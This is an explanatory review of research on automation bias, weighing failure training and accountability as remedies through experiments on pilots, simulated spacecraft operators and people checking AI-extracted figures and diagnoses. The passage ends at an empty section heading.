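# Failure training and accountability as remedies for over-reliance on automation

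## What is automation bias, and what are the two proposed remedies?

Automation bias is the use of an automated system's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. It affects people who work with decision aids, which are systems that raise alerts, give diagnoses or recommend actions but leave the decision to a person. Researchers first described it in aircraft cockpits in the 1990s, when computers had taken over much of the monitoring that pilots used to do. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots in simulated flights and described the automated cue as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

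Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. An omission error is a failure to act on a problem because the automation did not flag it. For example, someone who proofreads a letter only where the spellchecker has drawn a red line might send it with "form" in place of "from". A commission error is following a wrong automated recommendation despite available contrary information, as when a driver follows the satnav into a closed street, past the sign at the corner.

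Without the sign, the driver would have made a mistake but shown no bias, since there was nothing to weigh against the satnav. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) treat contrary evidence as part of the concept and require that the person have a realistic chance of getting at it. An analyst who has a few seconds per case and no time to verify anything falls outside the definition.

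Complacency, a related term, means checking an automated system less than is needed to verify what it reports. It concerns how much a person checks, while automation bias concerns what the person relies on, though the two overlap a good deal in practice. Jovchevski and colleagues call it weak automation bias when someone follows the aid without consulting the contrary evidence, which is close to complacency, and strong automation bias when someone has taken in that evidence and follows the aid anyway.

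Jovchevski and colleagues illustrate strong bias with an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in samples, with and without AI advice. In 67 of 560 AI-assisted estimates, the experts gave up their own assessment for the AI's. The switch improved the estimate 29 times and made a correct one wrong 38 times, so deferring did slightly more harm than good. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that whether trust is excessive depends on the system's actual performance, regardless of the user's confidence. This is their reply to the possible objection that experts who are unsure of their own judgement act reasonably when they defer to a good system.

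Automation bias also affects pilots. In 1992, Mosier and colleagues simulated an engine fire in which an automated checklist wrongly advised the crew to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three quarters of the pilots using that checklist did so, compared with a quarter of those using a paper one. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a later simulation in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

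### The same events, with and without an aid

People also miss things without automated aids, so a high error rate among people using an aid does not show that the aid caused the errors. Testing this requires giving the same events to people without the aid. The psychologist Linda Skitka describes such an experiment in *Automation*, a final report to NASA's Ames Research Center. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published it as a journal article, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999).

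The 80 participants were undergraduates. They worked at W/PANES (for Workload/PerformANcE Simulation), a NASA program that imitates the monitoring and tracking a pilot does. Its screen has four parts:

- In the top right, the participant uses a joystick to keep a moving circle lined up with the symbol for their own aircraft. This never stops, and it takes most of their attention.
- In the bottom right, a map shows the aircraft passing red and blue waypoints, and at each one the participant presses the matching button.
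- In the bottom left, gauges drift up and down and occasionally enter a red zone, which calls for another button press within ten seconds.
- The top left is for the decision aid, which announces events and recommends the response.

Only half the students had the aid. There were 100 events that required a response, spread over eight trials of a little more than eight minutes each. The aid handled 88 events correctly, failed to announce six, and gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted on the other six. Skitka told the aided students beforehand that the aid was not completely reliable but that their other instruments were always accurate, so they could find the right answer by checking the instruments. Afterwards, all of them correctly recalled that the instruments were accurate.

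On the six events that the aid did not announce, the aided students missed 2.44 on average. The unaided students missed 0.18 of the same six. Skitka counted an event as missed only if the student did nothing at all, so these were not cases of fumbling for the right button. Of the six wrong directives, the aided students followed 3.92. Only one student resisted all of them, and nearly a quarter of the group followed every one. (The unaided students received no directives, so the figure for commission errors has no control group to set against it.)

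The aid still improved overall performance. Across all 100 events, the aided students responded correctly to 88.67 on average and the unaided students to 83.68. On the 88 events where the aid worked, the aided students got 83.03 right, against 71.85 for the others, a gain of about 11 events. On the twelve events where it failed, they lost about six. If an error on one of those twelve events did more than about 1.8 times the harm of an error on one of the other 88, the students would have been better off without the aid. A missed waypoint in W/PANES has no real consequences, but in a real cockpit, where a commission error can mean shutting down a healthy engine, the ratio could be far higher. However, few people would fly with an aid that fails on 12 events in 100, and a more reliable one would do more good relative to the harm.

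This is a reason to look for remedies that keep the aid but change how the person uses it, in the hope of keeping the 11 events and recovering some of the six.

### Why people lean on the machine

In a 2010 review of the research, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey gave three causes for automation bias.

One reason people over-rely on automation is to save effort, since an aid that is usually right lets them skip the work of checking. Aviation Today quotes Skitka and colleagues as saying, "Most people will take the road of least cognitive effort."

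Another is people's tendency to credit automated systems with better powers of analysis than their own, often before using them. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which most participants expected in advance that an automated aid would do much better than a human assistant.

The remaining cause is diffusion of responsibility. People tend to make less effort when they share a task, which psychologists call social loafing, and someone working with an automated aid may treat it as a colleague who is also keeping watch. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watched a computer screen for brief flashes. Members of three-person groups made more than twice as many errors as people working alone.

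Skitka's questionnaire gives some support to the last two. Students who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility missed more events (a correlation of 0.44, where 1 would be a perfect match) and followed more wrong directives (0.66). The belief that the aid made them more accurate correlated with both kinds of error to a similar degree (0.44 and 0.59). But the students answered at the end of the session, so the correlations cannot show whether these beliefs came before or after their reliance on the aid. A person who has relied on an aid for an hour may well report afterwards that it took over the responsibility.

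Researchers disagree about how much of the bias comes from trust. Parasuraman and Manzey describe both complacency and automation bias as products of overtrust. Skitka and colleagues argued in 2000 that the bias comes mainly from limits on how people take in and process information, and less from beliefs about the machine's authority. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, Skitka's group found that these beliefs strongly predicted compliance when the contradicting data were easy to see, but that attention and effort mattered more when the data were harder to get.

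The W/PANES experiment fits awkwardly with the overtrust account, because the students relied too heavily on an aid that they thought was less reliable than it was. The aid announced 94% of events and its directives were right 94% of the time, but the students estimated these figures at about 81% and 82%. They gave their estimates at the end, after the failures. Still, within the group, students who thought the aid gave more wrong directives made fewer errors of both types. Skitka's discussion states this relation the other way round, but the correlations are with estimated failures, and they are negative. A lower opinion of the aid therefore seems to go with better checking, though it doesn't guarantee it.

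### What each remedy is meant to change

Failure training targets operators' trust in automation by exposing them to real or simulated failures, whereas ordinary instruction only mentions that failures can happen. An operator who has only seen the aid succeed has no reason to check it. If the aid fails in training while the instruments show the truth, the operator should judge it less reliable, learn that checking the instruments is useful, and check more in real work. But the operator might not notice the failure, might attribute it to the artificial setting, or might forget it after a month of faultless service. Experimenters have tested the idea by exposing some trainees to failures and only telling others about them.

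Accountability is the expectation of having to justify one's conduct to someone who may reward or penalise it. As a remedy, it is meant to increase the overseer's effort and sense of responsibility. An overseer who expects questions has a reason to gather evidence to cite later, since "the computer told me to" sounds like a weak answer. The overseer also knows that nobody will question the machine, which makes it harder to think of the machine as sharing the duty. The evidence that accountability works has been mixed from the start. In the 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues, imposing accountability on pilots did not significantly change their performance.

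The remedies don't match the causes as neatly as this suggests, since someone who trusts the aid less will probably also put in more effort. But each remedy leaves a different problem unsolved. Accountability doesn't teach overseers how the aid goes wrong, so a conscientious person may check hard in the wrong places. Failure training doesn't settle whose job it is to catch the error. Either remedy might counter weak bias by giving a person who never looked at the gauges a reason to look. In strong bias, the person looked, formed a correct view and then dropped it in favour of the machine's. They need grounds for believing their own eyes, and it is less clear that having to justify their decision gives them any.

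### People who check AI output

Most of this research concerns alarms and checklists, and today's AI systems are much more capable than the aid in W/PANES. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude in *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, that automation bias "persists with new AI tools". Their examples include medical diagnosis and AI-assisted writing.

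They draw in particular on an experiment reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), which asked 2,784 online workers in the United States to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted, and had to accept the value or mark it as incorrect. The researchers had in fact written these values by hand, copying the kinds of error that a language model had made on the same material.

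Beck and colleagues randomly varied three things. Some workers had to type in the right value whenever they marked one as incorrect. The first three suggestions were all wrong for some workers and all correct for the rest. Half could win a £0.75 bonus for finishing among the most accurate 10%. Everyone was then scored on the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong suggestion.

Accuracy was only about two thirds, when rejecting every suggestion unread would have scored 57%. Correction rates depended heavily on the type of error. People corrected 82% of the values with garbled digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They corrected only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for counting emissions, although those rules were printed on every screen.

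As the effort account predicts, workers who had to type in the right value made fewer corrections and let more wrong suggestions through. Bengio and colleagues report only this part of the result. The same workers also rejected fewer correct suggestions, and their overall accuracy was, if anything, slightly higher (68% against 66%), though the difference disappears in Beck and colleagues' fuller statistical model. A little extra work made people more likely to accept both right and wrong suggestions, which did not lower their overall accuracy in this task.

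Workers' trust in AI was also related to their performance. A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers had answered a survey on their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with a less favourable view caught more of the wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more good ones. Attitude predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Failure training relies on more scepticism making people better checkers, but the study does not show this because it did not assign attitudes at random.

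Neither the bonus nor the run of early errors made a meaningful difference, but these results do not show whether the two remedies work. Workers competing for 75 pence did not have to justify their decisions, as accountability would require. The early errors appeared as ordinary items in the task, so workers who missed them did not experience a failure they could learn from. Beck and colleagues suggest that the workers may already have been doing their best at something difficult. If so, both remedies may also do little, because the errors people missed most were ones they may not have known how to recognise.

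Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so their experiment cannot show how many errors the suggestions caused. Other studies do include such a group. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which people chose between job applicants. They showed little bias without AI recommendations, but when a simulated AI made severely biased recommendations, they followed them around 90% of the time.

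The effect can be just as large among specialists. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Experience helped, but the share still fell from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced readers, who were experts at exactly this task.

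Both of these experiments used simulated AI that made many errors, and real work may differ. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real consultations. To check whether doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments into their own, the researchers tried to distinguish the clinical notes of doctors who had its help from those of doctors who did not, and did little better than guessing. This suggests that doctors were not copying wholesale, but it is weaker evidence about automation bias, because the comparison covers all the notes together and might not reveal the few cases in which the chatbot was wrong and the doctor agreed with it.

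Bengio and colleagues list greater human accountability for decisions as one possible countermeasure, but they take it from research on automation other than AI. For AI itself, they mention periodic tests of employees and "reliance drills", which organisations could use to find out whether their staff depend too much on a system.

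## Do operators who have seen automation fail in training check it more carefully?

Failure training seems to make people check more, but mainly at the point where they have seen the automation fail. Three small laboratory experiments test this directly. Dietrich Manzey and colleagues at the Berlin Institute of Technology published two of them in 2008, and Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell published the third in 2016. In each, people learned to supervise a simulated technical system with an automated aid. Some of them saw the aid fail during training, and it later failed for everyone.

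### A simulation that records every check

The Berlin experiments used AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of the life-support system in a spacecraft cabin. It is based on a task that Hockey, Wastell and Sauer built in the 1990s to study how people do complex work under stress. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes a revised version in detail.

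The cabin's five subsystems automatically keep values such as oxygen, pressure and temperature within target ranges, so for long stretches the operator has nothing to correct. Occasionally a valve blocks, leaks or sticks open, or a sensor gives false readings. Someone then has to identify the faulty part and order the right repair.

An aid called AFIRA (Automated Fault Identification and Recovery Agent) helps with this. When it works, a fault goes as follows:

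1. A master alarm comes on, and the operator clicks an icon to confirm having noticed it.
2. AFIRA displays a diagnosis and a list of recommended actions.
3. The operator takes manual control of the affected subsystem, to keep its values in range for the time being.
4. The operator picks a repair order from a menu and sends it. If the order fits the real fault, the repair takes 60 seconds. If it doesn't, the fault remains, and the operator has to go on steering by hand until the right order goes out.
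5. AFIRA displays a message that the repair has succeeded. The operator makes sure that all values are back in range and switches off the alarm mode.

AFIRA can fail in two ways that matter for the experiments. In an automation miss, a part breaks but no alarm comes on, so the operator has to find the problem from the readings. In a false diagnosis, the alarm is real but AFIRA names the wrong fault, and an operator who follows its advice orders a repair that doesn't fix the problem.

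The operator can catch both failures because the screen also gives direct access to tank levels, gas flows and a graph of each subsystem over the past four minutes. These readings stay hidden until the operator clicks on them and disappear after ten seconds, so the experimenters can tell from the logged clicks which readings the operator checked. In W/PANES, the gauges were always visible, so the record couldn't show whether a student had looked at them.

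The operator must also fit checking around two other tasks. One is to write down a reading, such as the carbon dioxide level, once a minute. The other is to click as fast as possible on a connection symbol that appears at unpredictable times.

For each fault, the experimenters worked out beforehand which readings an operator would need in order to confirm or reject the diagnosis. The verification score is the share of those readings that the operator opened before ordering a repair:

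verification score = needed readings opened ÷ readings needed

Suppose AFIRA reports a leaking oxygen valve, and checking that diagnosis fully takes five readings (most faults in AutoCAMS take two to four). An operator who opens three of the five before ordering the repair scores 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6. Opening an unrelated reading, or opening the last two after ordering the repair, would not raise the score. A score of 0 means the operator accepted the diagnosis without opening any of the necessary readings. A score of 1 means they opened all of them, but not necessarily that they understood them. A few people who opened all the necessary readings still followed wrong advice.

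People check a little less when checking is harder. In the first of two experiments by Manzey and colleagues, engineering students completed 97.6% of the necessary checks when a diagnosis took two readings to verify, and 93.1% when it took three or four. They completed 91.1% for the hardest faults, where they also had to intervene in the system to tell two possible causes apart.

The same experiment also shows how often people follow a false diagnosis from AFIRA when they have been warned about the aid but have never seen it fail. Of the 56 students, 14 worked without the aid and 42 used one of three versions of it, which differed in how much of the repair work they automated. The training for those 42 included an explicit warning that the aid was not perfect and advice to check its diagnoses before acting. But every diagnosis they saw in training was correct, and so were the first 18 in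 the experiment. The next one was false, and 18 of the 42 students followed it. Thirteen of the 14 students without the aid identified the same fault correctly.

So on this fault, AFIRA led many students away from an answer they would probably have found on their own. As in W/PANES, the aid was still useful most of the time. On ordinary faults, students with AFIRA were right in nearly 100% of cases, compared with about 91% for students without it.

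### Training with false diagnoses

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) divided 24 people into two groups and told both that AFIRA could make mistakes. During training, AFIRA diagnosed all ten faults correctly for the warned group but misdiagnosed two of the ten for the trained group. In the test, the experimenters measured how thoroughly people verified AFIRA's diagnoses and recorded who followed a false one.

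The group that experienced two automation failures in training checked the automation significantly more than the other group. Both groups had received the same warning about failures, so the difference came from experiencing the failures rather than from the warning.

It's much less clear that the training prevented errors. According to Manzey and colleagues, 21% of the participants made a commission error, which is five out of 24. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey reported a reliable difference in checking, but with so few errors they could hardly have found one in errors too. Assuming two groups of 12, all five errors would have had to fall in the warned group for the difference to be statistically significant by the usual standard. A split of four in the warned group and one in the trained group would look like a large benefit, but chance alone would produce a split at least that favourable to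 the training about one time in six.

Some indirect evidence suggests that more checking means fewer errors. The people who followed the false diagnosis had generally accepted diagnoses without verifying them properly, and only a minority of those who checked everything made the mistake. This makes it plausible that the training would prevent some errors in a larger experiment. But people who check thoroughly without prompting may also understand the system better, so getting others to open the same readings might help less than the comparison suggests.

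This gap between checking and errors probably explains why papers disagree so much about failure training. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey considered it a suitable way to reduce complacency, though perhaps not to eliminate it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a study of software that warns doctors about prescribing errors, lists exposure to automation failures among the countermeasures that have had "little success". The training works fairly well at getting people to look at the information they should check, but there is little evidence that it reduces wrong prescriptions.

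### Training with misses

Manzey, Bahner and Hüper described training with false diagnoses in a 2006 conference paper, which probably reports the same experiment and so should not count as a second confirmation. Trained people verified AFIRA's diagnoses more thoroughly once an alarm had come on, but while AFIRA was silent they looked at the readings no more often than the warned group did. They had apparently become suspicious of its diagnoses but still trusted it to raise an alarm when something was wrong.

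The researchers had not set out to test for this difference, which appeared in exploratory analysis and may be due to chance. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, therefore ran the complementary experiment, in which the trained group experienced misses but no false diagnoses. If operators become suspicious only of the kind of failure they have experienced, this group should monitor the cabin more closely when the aid raises no alarm, but accept its diagnoses as readily as before.

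The experimenters recruited 24 engineering students, none of whom knew AutoCAMS, and excluded one for not following the procedure. The students attended two four-hour sessions and spent the first learning to find and repair faults without the aid, so they had the skills to check it. The second began with an hour of training on AFIRA, during which ten faults occurred. The experimenters told all the students that AFIRA could fail and that they should cross-check it. It worked perfectly for the warned group but missed two of the ten faults for the trained group, although every diagnosis it displayed was correct.

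A trainee can easily overlook a miss because nothing on the screen marks it. The experimenters therefore had students write down every fault they noticed and gave them feedback on their records after each 20-minute unit, so every student who finished the training learned that AFIRA had missed something. The description doesn't make it entirely clear whether the warned group kept the same records. If it didn't, some of the benefit may have come from practice in watching for faults and hearing the results, rather than from the failures themselves.

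The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. AFIRA handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth, handled the next two, missed the thirteenth and gave a false diagnosis for the fourteenth. Bahner and colleagues recorded an omission error if the student had not reacted to a missed fault by the time a value left the outer limits of its target range.

The researchers measured watchfulness as the number of readings a student opened per minute in the two minutes before a fault. Over the first nine faults, the trained group opened 19.06 readings a minute and the warned group 14.43. The trained group's rate was about a third higher, a difference that only just passes the conventional threshold for statistical significance.

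The difference in omission errors was much more striking, at least to begin with. Bahner and colleagues give percentages only, but in groups this small it is easy to work out the numbers of people that fit them:

| Event in the test | Warned only | Warned and trained on misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fault 10, first miss: did not notice in time | 8 of 10 (80%) | 2 of 11 (18.2%) |
| Fault 13, second miss: did not notice in time | 2 of 9 (22.2%) | 2 of 11 (18.2%) |
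| Fault 14, false diagnosis: followed it | about three quarters | about three quarters |

The result for the first miss is based on 21 people. Chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time, but just two more omissions in the trained group would have raised that probability above the usual 5% limit. The numbers also imply that two of the 23 students are missing from this comparison and three from the next, and the paper doesn't explain why. Their absence probably matters little for the first miss, because the gap would remain significant even if both missing students had been in the warned group and noticed the fault.

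By the second miss, the warned group had caught up with the trained group, probably because the first miss had taught its members what the trained group already knew. Eight of ten of them had let the cabin drift out of its safe range during that first miss. This is the first-failure effect, and it suggests that training with misses mainly prepares people for the first miss they meet afterwards. In a job where a missed fault does little harm and is soon discovered, people may learn the same thing at work. In a cockpit or an operating theatre, the first failure may kill someone, so it is well worth experiencing one in a simulator beforehand.

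Bahner and colleagues found no significant difference in the number of readings opened beforehand between students who noticed the first miss and those who did not. If the training works as intended, by making people look more often, those who noticed should have opened more. With 21 people, the study could easily have overlooked a difference. The training may also have changed what people looked for, so that a trained student who saw the oxygen level sinking understood that the alarm should have come on.

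### Suspicion that stays with the alarm

Practice with misses had no measurable effect on how students handled diagnoses. Over the first nine faults, both groups opened about 60% of the readings they needed. When AFIRA gave its false diagnosis at the end, 74% of the students (apparently 17 of 23) followed it, and the errors were split almost evenly between the groups.

Thorough checking was again a good predictor of who would catch the error. The students who rejected the false diagnosis had averaged 0.89 on the verification score over the first nine faults, when AFIRA was still working properly, compared with 0.49 for those who followed it. Neither their watchfulness during silence nor their omission errors helped to distinguish the two groups. Bahner and colleagues conclude that omission and commission errors are independent phenomena. A safer conclusion is that the 23 students showed no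 sign of a connection, since a moderate one would probably not have shown up in so small a group.

The same caution applies to comparing the groups' commission errors. There were 17 errors in all. Assuming 12 students were warned and 11 were trained, the difference would have been significant only if every warned student had followed the false diagnosis and no more than five trained students had. Training could therefore have prevented several errors without producing a significant difference.

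The order of events also makes the groups harder to compare. The false diagnosis came last, after two misses that everyone had experienced, so by then the warned group had some experience of failure too. The scores for the first nine faults are better evidence, because only the trained group had seen AFIRA fail by then. On those faults, the two groups verified its diagnoses equally little.

On the other hand, the order of the faults makes the overall figure more remarkable. AFIRA had already failed twice in the test, the second time on the previous fault, and most of the students had noticed at least the second failure. Around three quarters of them still followed its next instruction. An operator who has just noticed an aid's mistake is evidently not on guard against every other mistake it could make.

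Training with false diagnoses cannot fully explain why the rate of commission errors was much lower in the first Berlin experiment (21%) than in the second (74%). Both experiments included a warned group, prepared in much the same way with a warning and a flawless aid. In the first, at most five of the group's 12 members (42%) followed the false diagnosis, because there were only five such errors in the whole experiment. In the second, about three quarters of the warned group did. Something else must have made the false diagnosis in the second experiment harder to catch, perhaps the particular fault or its place at the end of a long session.

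### Both failures in one experiment

Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell (2016) tested both kinds of training in one experiment. They trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a simulated process control task, in which an automatic system detected and repaired faults. One group trained with a fully reliable system. The second group's system detected faults but sometimes misdiagnosed them, and the third group's sometimes failed to detect them. A week later, all three groups took a three-hour test that included a misdiagnosis and a miss.

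People who had trained with misses showed very high automation bias when they encountered a false diagnosis. This agrees with the second Berlin experiment, although a different team ran this study and tested people a week after training instead of on the same day. Together, the two results make it fairly unlikely that the lack of carry-over in Berlin was due to chance in a small sample, at least from misses to false diagnoses.

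The evidence for the opposite direction is weaker. The claim that practice with false diagnoses doesn't make people watch more closely for misses rests on the exploratory finding in the 2006 paper. That finding is about how often people looked at the readings, and people can notice more without looking more often.

Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell also found that false diagnoses led to far more errors of over-reliance than misses did, so practice with misses does not help with the more dangerous of the two failures. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) found a similar result in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*. They let people get used to an aid that worked perfectly over several trials, and then, without warning, the aid gave either no advice or wrong advice. Both failures made people slower and less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more.

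An automation miss may be a milder failure than wrong advice only for people who have some reason to expect it. Wrong advice looks exactly like right advice, whereas someone who notices that the advice is missing knows they have to work the problem out alone. But a miss can be just as hard to spot. In the second Berlin experiment, eight of ten warned students overlooked their first miss, an error rate as high as the one for the false diagnosis.

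### Why the lesson is so narrow

The results fit better with the view that people trust each function of an aid separately than with the view that they have one general level of trust in it. If trust were general, any failure should make people more careful with everything the aid does. Bahner and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which a single failure dramatically reduced trust in automation.

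Meyer draws a similar distinction for simple warning systems. Compliance means acting on a warning, and reliance means taking the absence of a warning to mean that all is well. False alarms and misses seem to affect the two differently, but researchers still disagree about whether compliance and reliance are fully independent. There is also evidence against the idea that people keep different kinds of trust separate. Muir and Moray found in 1996 that distrust of one function of a system spread to others. Bahner and colleagues note the contradiction but don't resolve it.

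In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, the students had good reason to judge the alarm and the diagnoses separately. During training, AFIRA missed two of ten faults, but all eight diagnoses it displayed were right. A student who concluded that the alarm was unreliable and the diagnoses were sound was correct on that evidence. Bahner and colleagues consider this good in principle, because trust should match the reliability of each function. They had also told the students that failures could occur and that they should cross-check, but this general warning may have had little effect after eight correct diagnoses in a row.

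Practice with only one kind of failure might even do some harm. A trainee who learns that the automation can miss faults may relax when an alarm does come on, because the feared failure has not happened this time. None of the three experiments establishes this. Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell saw very high automation bias in people trained with misses, which is consistent with this explanation but also with the training having made no difference to how people treat diagnoses.

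Their participants also rated their trust in the system. The different kinds of training had produced different levels of trust, but these differences disappeared during the test. An organisation would therefore learn little about whether its failure training had worked by asking staff how far they trust the system, and would do better to watch what they check.

### What a syllabus has to contain

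Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should cover each automated function and the ways it can fail. For AFIRA, this means including at least one unannounced fault and at least one false diagnosis. Training should probably also include a correct diagnosis with the wrong list of actions, and an alarm when there is no fault, because operators might judge the risk of each of those failures separately too. The three experiments included neither.

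The length of such a list depends on how finely people distinguish between kinds of failure. The experiments show that they distinguish the alarm from the diagnosis, but not whether someone who has seen AFIRA mistake a leak for a blockage will be more careful the next time it reports a defective sensor. There is some reason to hope so, since two false diagnoses in the first Berlin experiment raised checking across the test as a whole, and two examples can hardly have covered every kind of fault in the simulation. If caution does carry over in this way, a syllabus needs an example for each function rather than for each possible mistake, which would keep it to a manageable length. Such training would also offer some protection against unforeseen mistakes in functions that trainees have learned to doubt.

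This matters a good deal for newer systems, whose mistakes are harder to list in advance. van Paassen (2024) holds that simulator training with automation and equipment failures will remain necessary when AI comes into the workplace. But AFIRA has only a few functions, each with its own place on the screen. When a language model summarises a report, extracts a figure and explains it in a single paragraph, it is much less obvious what the separate functions are, or whether the reader would divide them up as the training's designer did.

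In the Berlin training, the experimenters first taught everyone to diagnose faults by hand, and they made sure trainees found out when the aid failed. Both steps are easy to leave out when copying the training. Trainees who don't find out that the aid missed a fault might trust it more afterward. Even if they learn to distrust its diagnoses, they might not know which readings to check unless they can diagnose faults by hand.

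Extra checking also takes time. The trained students in the second Berlin experiment opened almost five more readings a minute than the others, while they were also supposed to record values and click on the connection symbol. Bahner and colleagues did not report whether performance on these side tasks suffered. Some loss would be easy to accept with an aid that fails as often as AFIRA did in the test, but the same amount of checking might do more harm than good with an aid that fails once in several thousand cases.

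The benefit of the full syllabus is still a conjecture, because each trained group in the three experiments practised with only one kind of failure. The case for combining them rests on the expectation that their separate effects will add up, which they may well do. But a trainee who sees the alarm, a diagnosis and a recommended action fail in turn within an hour could also decide that the aid isn't worth using, and lose its benefit in the many cases when it is right.

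## How long does the effect last, and how often must failures occur?

A single failure can make people check an automated aid more thoroughly for at least the next two hours. There is hardly any evidence about longer periods, although a good system may run for months between failures.

### One failure, then a run of correct diagnoses

The main evidence comes from a larger experiment with AutoCAMS, the simulated spacecraft cabin that the Berlin group also used in its training studies. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reports the experiment, which involved 88 engineering students, and a 2012 article by Manzey and colleagues describes it in more detail. The students first spent two sessions learning to diagnose and repair faults by hand. They then used a version of AFIRA, the diagnostic aid, that carries out the whole repair as soon as the operator confirms its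 diagnosis. AFIRA made no mistakes in the practice trial, but the experimenters warned all the students that it could make them and told them to cross-check every diagnosis.

AFIRA's first diagnosis of the working session was wrong for half the students. It then gave either 5 correct diagnoses, which took half an hour, or 20, which took two hours. The next diagnosis, the critical test, was false. This was the second failure for students who had seen the early one and the first for everyone else. All the students expected to work for two and a half hours, so none could tell when the session was about to end.

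The table gives the number who followed the false diagnosis at the end.

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (5%) |

This is the clearest evidence so far that experiencing a failure reduces errors as well as increasing checking, but it is not strong. If the early failure had made no difference, a split at least as uneven as nine to two would occur by chance just under 5% of the time. With one more error among the students who had seen the early failure, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

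This was not strictly failure training either, because the early failure came during the work rather than in a course beforehand. People may take a failure on the job more seriously than one in a training exercise.

In the study by Reichenbach and colleagues, students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses made no more errors overall than those who had seen five. The researchers had expected the longer run to do harm. They assumed that each correct diagnosis raises trust a little, so the operator checks less, and checks less still when nothing bad happens. They also assumed that a failure lowers trust much more than a correct diagnosis raises it. Students who had seen an early failure made two errors, both after the longer run, as one would expect if the lesson were fading. But chance alone would produce that result about one time in four.

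The checking showed no sign of fading. In the two groups that worked for two hours, students who had seen the early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify AFIRA's correct diagnoses, while the others opened 92.0%. If each diagnosis took three readings to verify, the first group would have skipped one or two of the 60 readings needed for 20 diagnoses, and the second about five. The gap was small but lasted through all four half-hours.

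Trust followed a different pattern. Students rated their trust in AFIRA before each half-hour, and the question was placed in a longer questionnaire to disguise its purpose. The early failure caused a sharp drop that was still visible after five correct diagnoses. It took about 20 to make up for the failure, and even then the ratings stayed below those of students who had seen no failure. A second failure lowered trust again, but by less than the first.

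So the students kept checking while much of their distrust wore off. Checking may have become a habit that no longer depended on how they felt about the aid. If so, the effect of failure training could outlast the distrust, which is likely to fade in any job where the aid works well. But two hours within one session is a short time to test a habit, and both groups were already checking nearly everything.

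### Looking without seeing

People can open the right reading without taking it in. In the first of the two experiments that Manzey and colleagues reported in 2012, 18 students followed the false diagnosis, and 11 of them had first opened every reading they needed to recognize that it was wrong.

On the earlier faults, when AFIRA was right, the students who would later miss the error spent as long on each reading as those who would catch it. When the false diagnosis came, the students who caught it spent much longer on each reading, while the others kept to their usual pace.

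The researchers examined this more directly in the experiment with 88 students by stopping the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the last diagnosis. The student then had to report what AFIRA had diagnosed, which readings they had opened to check it, and how the critical readings related to each other.

Of the 11 students who followed the false diagnosis, six had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four could not correctly report what the readings showed. Three said the flow of nitrogen had been at its standard level, when it had been much lower. The fourth could not recall how two of the readings related to each other, although the log showed that this student had opened both. Only one of the 11 knew all the facts that contradicted the diagnosis and followed AFIRA anyway, and that student could give no clear reason. Of the 77 who rejected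 the false diagnosis, all but four recalled everything they had checked.

Manzey and colleagues call this a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect. They compare it to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere. After the first experiment, they doubted that students had interpreted the readings to fit the diagnosis, because the students were well trained and the readings contradicted it unambiguously.

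The second experiment gives some reason to doubt this. A normal nitrogen flow is what the three students would have found if AFIRA had been right. They may have glanced at the value without registering it and later worked out what it must have been, or they may have seen what they expected to see. The students answered the questions after committing to a diagnosis, so their answers can't distinguish between these explanations, and there were only four such students.

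Under either explanation, few of these errors were cases of strong automation bias, because most of the students who made them had never really taken in the contrary evidence.

This makes the verification scores harder to interpret, since a person can click on every reading out of routine. The early failure made students open more readings, but they did not take significantly longer over the diagnoses, so they may have learned to complete the procedure but not to read more attentively. A trainer could ask trainees to state what value a reading should have if the aid is right, then open it and report the actual value. None of these experiments tried this, but it would at least make it difficult to click through without looking.

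### Constant and varying reliability

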